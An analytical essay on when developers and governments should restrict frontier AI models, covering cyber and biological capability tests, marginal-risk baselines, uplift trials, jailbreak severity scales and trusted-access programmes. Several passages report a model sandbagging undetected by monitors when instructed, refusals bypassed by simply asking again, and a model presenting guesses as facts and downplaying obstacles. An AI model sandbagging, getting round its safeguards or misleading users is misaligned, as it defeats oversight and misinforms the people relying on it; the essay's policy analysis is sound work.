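Biological abilities are harder to test, because testers can't ask a model to help build a weapon and then see whether the weapon works. They rely on indirect evidence, such as questions about laboratory methods or trials with harmless materials. Anthropic has two thresholds, a lower one for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November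 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. If he is right, a finding that a model is just below the higher threshold is not very reassuring, and the developer should leave a margin for what its tests miss.

Following the rule also does more harm to a developer's business as the thresholds rise. If a developer wrongly assumes that its model has crossed the lower threshold, the result is mostly unnecessary refusals that frustrate some biologists. At a threshold where the developer might have to withhold the model, the same mistake could cost it a large part of its revenue, so it has more reason to decide that the tests have ruled out the danger.

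### From ability to harm

Critics of capability tests object that simulated networks have no active defenders. AISI agrees that this has been true of its ranges, which have also lacked penalties for setting off alarms. It adds that a real attacker would first have to get into the network, and then avoid or act faster than any security team. But many real organisations don't have a capable security team. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks by themselves. His assessment supports a narrower form of the first premise, limited to poorly watched networks, which are common enough for the harm to be serious.

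A model might also deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without OpenAI's monitors noticing when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, so the test shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed but isn't evidence that it has hidden its abilities. Sandbagging casts doubt on low scores far more than high ones, because a model can pretend to be unable to break into a browser but can't fake a working break-in. It is therefore a reason to distrust a developer's report that a model is harmless, but hardly a reason to doubt the results for Astra.

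A more basic objection is that a model can be capable of harm without causing any. Locksmiths can open most front doors, and nobody restricts them for that alone. An attack needs someone who wants to carry it out, and the damage depends on what they do once they are inside. In Zero Energy, the models had to recover one password, which is much less serious than shutting down a hospital. The browser attack is closer to severe harm, since an attacker could put it on a web page and wait for visitors, but it would work only until the browser's makers fix the flaws.

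Supporters of restriction can reply that ability is the part of the risk that a developer can measure before anybody gets hurt. A model's ability also determines the most damage a single malicious user could do with it, and among millions of users, a few probably will be malicious. This is a good reason to require safeguards, but it justifies withholding the model only if the safeguards are likely to fail.

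The evidence on that point is mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, because a jailbreak that fails once may well fail again, or higher, because an attacker may learn from each refusal. The test also left out OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring, and OpenAI can ban an account after the third or fourth suspicious attempt. So for a model that stays on the developer's servers, the third premise is doubtful, and it is usually better to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the riskiest abilities.

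### Downloadable weights

The argument is much stronger when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because most of the safeguards aren't published with them and users can train the model to stop refusing. Sometimes users don't need to retrain it. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, occasionally refused to reverse-engineer software, but asking again got past the refusal. The third premise is close to certain when weights are published, so the decision depends almost entirely on what the model can do and how harmful that is.

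A developer can't recall open weights if testers discover a dangerous ability a month after release. Users may also make the model more capable by training it further or giving it better tools, so the developer has to judge before release how capable it could become. This is a good reason to hold open weights to a lower capability threshold than a hosted service.

Closed models don't keep their lead for long. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability. The gap has since narrowed to between 4 and 6 months, and Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. AISI is more cautious and notes that the narrower gap does not show whether open models will repeat the large jumps of spring 2026.

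Supporters of open weights can use these figures too. If an ability will be freely available in half a year whatever one company does, withholding one model prevents only a few months of harm. An American restriction also doesn't bind a developer in China. Open weights let researchers study a model freely and let a hospital check its own software in private. Restricting them leaves the most capable systems under the control of a few companies, which also judge whether their own models are safe.

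These are good arguments for publishing a model whose abilities are already widely available, because the marginal risk is then small. They are weaker for the first model with a dangerous new ability, because attackers have no equivalent to switch to. A delay of a few months can then help defenders a lot if they use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone else can look for them. A developer could keep such a model on its own servers for that period and then publish the weights, which would delay researchers' access but not prevent it. The delay is much less useful to organisations that are slow to install the fixes, or that run old systems nobody can patch, which Haigh advises them to replace or take offline.

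## Restricting a model for what people would do with it

A misuse-based justification rests on what identifiable kinds of people, such as a ransomware gang or a terrorist cell, would do with a model after allowing for its safeguards. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some people want to do X, such as releasing a pathogen or shutting down a hospital's computers.
2. The model, with its safeguards on, would help them do X beyond the help they can already get.
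3. X would cause severe harm.
4. Limiting access to the model would deny them that help.
5. So the developer or a government should limit access.

Because the second premise takes safeguards into account, this argument can support withholding a mediocre model with weak safeguards while releasing a stronger one with good safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it accepted that the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology carried a substantial risk of uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person beyond what their existing tools provide. Anthropic in effect rejected the second premise, releasing the model because it thought the safeguards had become robust enough.

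The first premise needs support, because groups that attempt mass killing are rare. People who work on biological risk often mention Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, as The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on extreme risks, says that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI could supply the expertise to malicious people who are otherwise average. The rarity of past attacks is therefore only weak evidence of how rare they would be if AI made that expertise easy to get.

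### Uplift and marginal risk

Suppose an attacker's attempt succeeds with probability p₀ using the tools they would have anyway, and with probability p₁ if they also have the model. The uplift is p₁ − p₀. If attackers make N attempts a year and each success does harm H, then

marginal risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

Suppose 100 gangs a year each try to break into a hospital's network. Existing tools give each gang a 10% chance, and a successful attack costs $10 million, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. A new model without safeguards would raise each gang's chance to 14%. The uplift is 4 percentage points and the marginal risk is $40 million a year. If safeguards stop three in four gangs from getting any help, the marginal risk falls to $10 million. Without safeguards, the marginal risk would also be $10 million if a rival's product had already raised each gang's chance to 13%.

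*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates. It also recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a model that triples a novice's chance of making a weapon adds a lot of risk if the chance was one in a hundred, but very little if it was one in a million.

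The formula treats N as fixed, although a model might also encourage more people to try. Another limitation is that nobody can measure p₁ for a whole biological attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra points out that information is one small step. The attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Researchers can test only parts of this process and have to guess at the rest.

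The result also depends heavily on what p₀ includes. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the technology of some past year, the company's own last model, and a competitor's model. OpenAI sets its thresholds relative to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's biological uplift relative to the tools of 2023. Meta's framework, as of October 2025, counted a model as critical only if the disaster would not happen without that particular model, which is very hard to show once a second company sells a similar one. Microsoft considers the open-weight models available at the time. Stelling and colleagues object that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

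### The trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Random assignment gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everybody worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

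The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference on this measure.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed each of 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data therefore fit anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

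Very few people finished, which made a real effect easy to miss. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they actually saw without AI, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The low numbers were still informative, because experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey of 30 forecasters and 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Lowering them seems right for novices using mid-2025 models.

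The trial does not settle whether later models would help novices, because that depends on why the novices failed. If they mostly lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help them much. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which is some evidence for this explanation. But Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told Hindustan Times for *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly gave answers that looked plausible but were wrong. A later analysis of the participants' chats by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, also found frequent bad advice, according to a November 2026 notice in Homeland Security Newswire. Newer models tend to give fewer wrong answers, so they may help novices more.

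People also get better at using these tools. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could process images. But the trial spared everyone some of the hardest parts of a real attack. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials supplied, and they didn't have to join the separate steps into one process.

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so a developer can't wait for a study like this before every release. In its commentary, METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. If a trial finds a problem with a hosted model, the developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. METR accepts that this doesn't work for irreversible releases, such as published weights.

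### Trials on paper, and trials with experts

AI helps novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The models were from roughly the same generation as those in the Hong trial, so the results differ largely because answering a question about laboratory work is different from doing it.

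The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This is a problem for developers whose case for release depends on those safeguards, although most of them have since tightened their biological safeguards.

Newer trials have used people with more training. In tests published in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 kinds of mistake, any of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve biologists used a version of Mythos Preview without its trained refusals, and their plans averaged 4.3 mistakes. Ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview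 group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. But even the best plan had two mistakes, so none would have worked.

By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, expertise in the exact field seemed to matter less. In an exercise Anthropic describes, two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The model also presented guesses as figures and reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors.

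These are small trials that a company ran on its own products, and the groups worked under slightly different conditions. Still, they suggest that for now a model helps a trained biologist more than a beginner. In the formula, N is much smaller for trained biologists, since few of them want to hurt anybody, but p₁ may be much higher. The Hong trial measured neither number for this group.

The expert trials also cover only written plans. In its commentary, METR expects laboratory trials with experts to be considerably harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work needs stricter oversight.

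### What people have already done with AI

Evidence of actual misuse supports the first premise more strongly than the fourth. In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers reported that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The Irish Times reports that the group used them for combat operations and the design of explosive devices as well as propaganda. So at least one violent group wants this help and has obtained some of it from companies whose rules forbid it. This doesn't show how much the help improved the group's bombs. A group that uses five companies' models would also lose little if one company cut it off.

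A criminal can also get around a restriction. Withdrawing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 does not stop someone from running an open model on a rented server. Someone else might buy illicitly resold access to a hosted model, but the developer can reduce such resale by checking identities and banning accounts.

Supporters of restriction can answer that a successful restriction would push criminals towards other models. If the strongest models are hard to get, criminals will use weaker ones, and their attacks should be easier to stop. Evidence of misuse with weaker models therefore can't show whether a restriction worked or was unnecessary.

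In biology, open models weaken the fourth premise further. Guerra's team at RAND tested several and found them comparable to frontier models, with safeguards that were easy and cheap to remove. She therefore recommends adding obstacles at every step toward an attack. Besides controlling access to models, governments can have DNA synthesis companies screen their orders, watch for early signs of misuse, and prepare to respond quickly and identify the attacker. These other measures work whichever model the attacker used.

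### When a jailbreak makes a deployment unsafe

When someone jailbreaks a model, the help it gives rises towards what it would give without safeguards. The added risk depends on what the jailbreak unlocks, whether other safeguards still catch the abuse, who can get the jailbreak, whether the help goes beyond what other tools offer, and how quickly the developer can fix it. In the hospital example, safeguards kept the marginal risk down to $10 million a year. A jailbreak that reached every gang and lasted all year would push it back up to $40 million. If the developer fixed the jailbreak within a month, it would add about $2.5 million.

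Until mid-2026, companies and governments had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. This became a practical problem in June, when a report from Amazon researchers about Fable 5 led to the US order against the model. CNAS then proposed a way for US officials to assess jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after it restored Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on the scale. The CNAS and Anthropic proposals each have four axes, three of which largely match.

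| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Help beyond the attacker's existing tools | Capability gain | Unlocks, which also covers how dangerous the help is |
| Range of tasks the jailbreak works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Effort needed to turn it into a working attack | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Length of task it keeps working for | No separate axis | Depth |
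| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Under Anthropic's draft, reviewers score a jailbreak on each axis and add the scores. The total puts it in one of five bands: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

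Reviewers may raise this first result but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another open problem. Adding scores can give a very dangerous jailbreak a moderate total because it is narrow and secret, and letting reviewers raise the result partly corrects this. The rule also stops a company from lowering an embarrassing score afterwards, though not from scoring an axis too low to begin with.

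Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the attacker's capability gain would have been real, and reviewers would have gone on to score the other axes. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the attacker's capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak is CJS-0.

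CNAS's scale has an axis for depth, which Anthropic's draft captures only indirectly, through breadth. Depth matters because a jailbreak that works for one question is much less useful to an attacker than one that holds while an agent works for hours, especially now that some models can carry out a long attack by themselves. Anthropic's separate axis for effort is also useful, since only some jailbreaks need an expert to turn them into an attack. Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity, while CNAS's would also apply to a jailbreak that unlocks biological or chemical help.

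The larger difference is that CNAS wants the government to do the scoring. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge how severe it is. The government would then base its response on the results, from having the developer patch the jailbreak to cutting off public access. An assessment by officials would be more credible than a company's score for its own product, and testing rival models would also show whether withdrawing only one model would achieve anything.

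### A baseline that rises with every release

Log4Shell now scores zero because defenders learned to detect and fix it. But a capability gain can also shrink because a rival has released a model that gives attackers the same help, which makes nobody safer.

Suppose four developers release models one after another, and each model raises the gangs' chance of breaking into a hospital by one percentage point over the last. Each release then adds $10 million a year in expected damage compared with the models already on sale. If the limit is $15 million a year, all four pass, and yearly expected damage ends up $40 million higher. If each release were instead compared with the original 10% chance, the second would fail because it would bring the total increase to $20 million.

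*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look safe as an increment while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It also finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that when baselines shift, the total may rise undetected. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

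A blunter version appears in *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That risk is surely no more acceptable if other laboratories are just as careless. In the comments, the poster supposes that there are three AI developers, each with an independent 80% risk, presumably of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2% with three developers and 96% with two, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, and each could truthfully call its marginal risk small.

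When a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level, the added risk may be larger than it looks. Williams and colleagues say misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The researchers doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. For harms that come from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, every additional user adds risk whatever the rival does.

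Marginal risk and total risk are different measures, and a developer or official deciding about one model needs to know both. If four equally dangerous models are on sale and a government withdraws one, most attackers will use the other three. The total risk may well be intolerable, but withdrawing one model would hardly reduce it and would also take that model away from its honest users.

A fixed baseline solves much of the problem. Developers can compare a model with the tools of a past year to decide whether it needs strong safeguards, as OpenAI does, and with current tools to estimate what withholding it would achieve. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes too high. Reporting the results of both comparisons would at least show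 that risk is accumulating.

Fixed baselines become outdated in cybersecurity because defences change too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that an ability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. A fixed 2021 baseline, for example, would still count a model's ability to find Log4Shell as uplift. Reviewers therefore need to lower a score when defenders have caught up, but not just because another company has released an equally dangerous model. A single developer cannot bring down the total risk that several developers created, so limiting all of their models at once would take a government or an agreement among the developers.

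## Restricting a model because it serves both attack and defence

An ability is dual use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, fixing a software flaw and exploiting it both require knowing about it, so blocking a model from finding flaws hurts people who would have used it for protection. Restricting help with making a nerve agent is easier to justify, because hardly anyone needs that help for legitimate work.

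The term "dual-use" is older than AI. In export control, it describes items with both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can shape parts for cars or missiles. Governments list such items and require a licence to send some of them to certain countries or buyers. According to Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), the Commerce Department based its June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law of this kind.

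Biologists use the narrower term "dual use research of concern". In US policy since 2012, it has meant life-science research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The words "of concern" exclude the large amount of ordinary microbiology that could help a poisoner only indirectly. Research that meets the definition usually requires a plan to reduce the risk, and it often goes ahead.

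So calling something "dual-use" doesn't settle whether to restrict it in either field. Most useful tools would qualify, including kitchen knives and chemistry textbooks. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a Commerce Department agency studied "dual-use foundation models" with open weights in 2024 and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them.

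### Who gains more, and who gains first

To get from "dual use" to a restriction, one has to compare the two groups of users:

1. The ability helps attackers more than defenders, or helps them sooner.
2. A developer or government can tell the groups apart well enough to give the ability mainly to defenders.
3. Sorting users this way costs defenders less than it saves them.
4. So only users who pass the checks should get the ability.

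It is hard to show that attackers gain more overall. Schneier (2026) writes in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that the mathematics of cryptography favours defence, because adding one bit to a key makes slightly more work for the defender and doubles the attacker's work. He describes the rest of computer security as a more even arms race, in which each new attack leads to a new defence. A better model helps both sides of that race. Anthropic predicts in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that developers will eventually use such models to catch flaws before they ship software, which would favour defenders.

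The claim that attackers gain sooner is much easier to support. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it. Suppose attackers take f days to find and exploit a flaw, and defenders take r days to find it, fix it and install the fix everywhere. If both sides get the model on the same day, the software is exposed for r − f days. If defenders get the model L days earlier, the exposure falls to r − f − L days, or to zero if L is at least r − f. With f = 5 and r = 95, a 60-day head start cuts the exposure from 90 days to 30.

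Attackers can sometimes work out what a flaw was by studying the patch that fixes it. Anthropic gives this as a reason for stopping Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically, even though it lets the model find many kinds of flaw.

An argument based on timing, though, holds only until defenders have caught up or attackers have an equivalent model. After that, the restriction mostly inconveniences honest users.

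### Anthropic's four categories of request

One way to separate attack from defence is to look at what the user asks for. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list treats all security abilities as dual use to some extent and sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | Reason for its place | Intended response |
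|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Offers attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal, or could do extreme harm | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing an exploit for a penetration test, a mock attack that the target's owner has authorised | Normal professional work that looks just like a real attack | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
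| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models can already find | Mostly helps defence | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

The boundaries between categories are less clear than they appear in the table. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques. A security team may need to practise evading antivirus software, for example. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because they can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks. It treats taking malware apart to see how it works as benign but prohibits debugging malware, although both tasks require understanding the same code. The distinction still makes sense, because security firms take malware apart every day, while debugging makes the malware more effective.

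Anthropic's rule on vulnerability finding is the most debatable. It treats finding a certain kind of flaw as high-risk if no other widely available model can do it. When rivals catch up, the same task becomes low-risk, since attackers could use a rival's model and blocking Fable 5 would only hold back defenders. This is reasonable for a single decision, but it lets a careless competitor loosen the rule. The rule is also hard to apply, because a classifier often has to judge a request before anyone knows whether the code contains a flaw, let alone how hard the flaw is to find.

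### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Classifiers make mistakes on borderline requests, so Anthropic deliberately sets them to allow only requests that look very clearly safe and to block some it thinks are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this the "safety margin".

A classifier might score each request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous) and block everything above 0.5. An attacker could then reword a dangerous request so that it scores 0.45 and passes. If the developer lowers the limit to 0.2, the classifier catches that request but also blocks every harmless one that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. This safety margin also makes small jailbreaks less useful, because someone who gets slightly past the limit mostly gains access to things that were never dangerous. Anthropic puts the jailbreak behind the June order in this category.

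Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic then trained another classifier in response to the jailbreak. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The fallback to Opus 4.8 is of limited use to people who needed the stronger model.

Blocking benign requests affects security workers most, because their honest requests look the most like attacks. OpenAI made a similar trade-off with Astra. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Developers can block fewer benign requests as their classifiers improve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes an update that made the biology classifier block many fewer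 of them than at launch.

### Checking the user

A classifier can't reliably distinguish a hired penetration tester from a criminal who types the same words. Trusted access deals with this by checking who the user is.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners using Mythos Preview. The founders included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. ITWeb lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency,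 ENISA, among the members.

OpenAI admits many more people, at different levels. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and planned in April to expand it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers:

- **Daybreak Blue** makes some models refuse less often when the user is doing defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Individuals can apply. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key.
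- **Daybreak Red** covers penetration testing and exploit development, and includes models specialised for cybersecurity. Only organisations can apply. The newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval.

Members may use either tier only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell access. A contract doesn't guarantee that a customer will be approved.

OpenAI has been slower to open its strongest general models. At Astra's launch, it planned to extend the advanced cyber abilities to Blue users. By the end of November, only Blue users inside an organisation that also had Red approval could use them, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself. Independent researchers generally still could not get either model with fewer refusals.

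These checks verify a person's identity but not their intentions. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect them to prevent all misuse. A dishonest employee of an approved company would pass, but would be using a traceable account, and a thief who stole a password would still need the physical key. Imperfect checks are still worthwhile if they keep out most attackers and make the rest easier to catch.

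Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes or a standards body do the sorting, because developers' own classifications lack independent checks. This might stop a developer from favouring its best customers, but it could also take longer, which is a disadvantage when the aim is to give defenders a few extra months.

### What defenders found, and how much they fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

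The results for open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, are more revealing because Anthropic reported what happened at each stage:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate, across more than 1,000 projects | 6,202 |
| Checked by experts, mostly at outside firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and that severe | 1,094 |
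| Reported to the people who maintain the software | about 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The flaws Mythos Preview reported were usually real, but it overstated the severity of many. Worryingly, maintainers had fixed only about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a lower rate, with 97 fixes for 1,596 disclosed flaws.

This was partly because maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and because some fixes go unannounced. But many maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, though Anthropic doesn't give their severity.

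SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's engineers also used a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find two serious flaws in Chrome, which Google then patched, and three critical ones in a popular database.

All this supports giving defenders early access, but it also shows that L in the formula is only part of the problem. If nobody has time to write and install the fixes, r stays large, and a longer head start mostly adds to a list of known, unfixed flaws that would be valuable to a thief.

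### The objections from defenders

On 14 June 2026, two days after the Commerce Department's order, security experts published an open letter asking the government to lift it. They addressed the letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Virginia Business' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) reported more than 50 signers, and a day later Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reported more than 100. The signers argued that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

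The signers had a point, although security companies have a commercial interest in keeping good tools. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so the ban on foreign nationals also cut off the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence, the people a dual-use restriction is supposed to favour. The signers were objecting to this order, not necessarily to vetting users. Nationality is a crude substitute for vetting because it excludes a security engineer at a Canadian hospital but admits an American criminal.

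Foreign defenders also waited longer to get the model back. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with officials on access for the wider group of American and foreign partners.

Small organisations have a more lasting complaint, because Glasswing has about 200 members and Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Choosing members by how many people an attack could affect is sensible when places are scarce, since one fix by a big supplier protects all its customers, but it doesn't help a small hospital running old software that no supplier still maintains. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to Daybreak and invited local governments, non-profits and open-source maintainers to register for access, training and technical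 help, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. The training may matter as much as the access, since a town with no security staff can't do much with a list of flaws.

Another objection is that the lead over other developers is short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without good safeguards. OpenAI released Astra five months after Glasswing began. A critic can fairly ask whether delaying attackers by half a year is worth inconveniencing thousands of defenders.

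Whether a six-month head start is long enough depends on how quickly the software can be fixed. Among the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found and maintainers patched, the average patch took two weeks. Six months is therefore plenty for a browser that updates itself, but far too little for a water plant's control system that operators are afraid to shut down. A head start also gives defenders time for measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring two-factor authentication and keeping logs that can be used to detect intruders.

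Officials and companies agree that defenders have little time. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies gave organisations a similar deadline, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. These warnings support giving some defenders a head start, but also extending it to others quickly, because a defender who gets access in month five has lost most of the benefit.

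### When the dangerous thing is a discovery

Withdrawing a model or checking who uses it does little to contain a mathematical discovery the model has already made, because the method can be written down and used without the model by anyone who understands it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had discoveries of this kind about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private.

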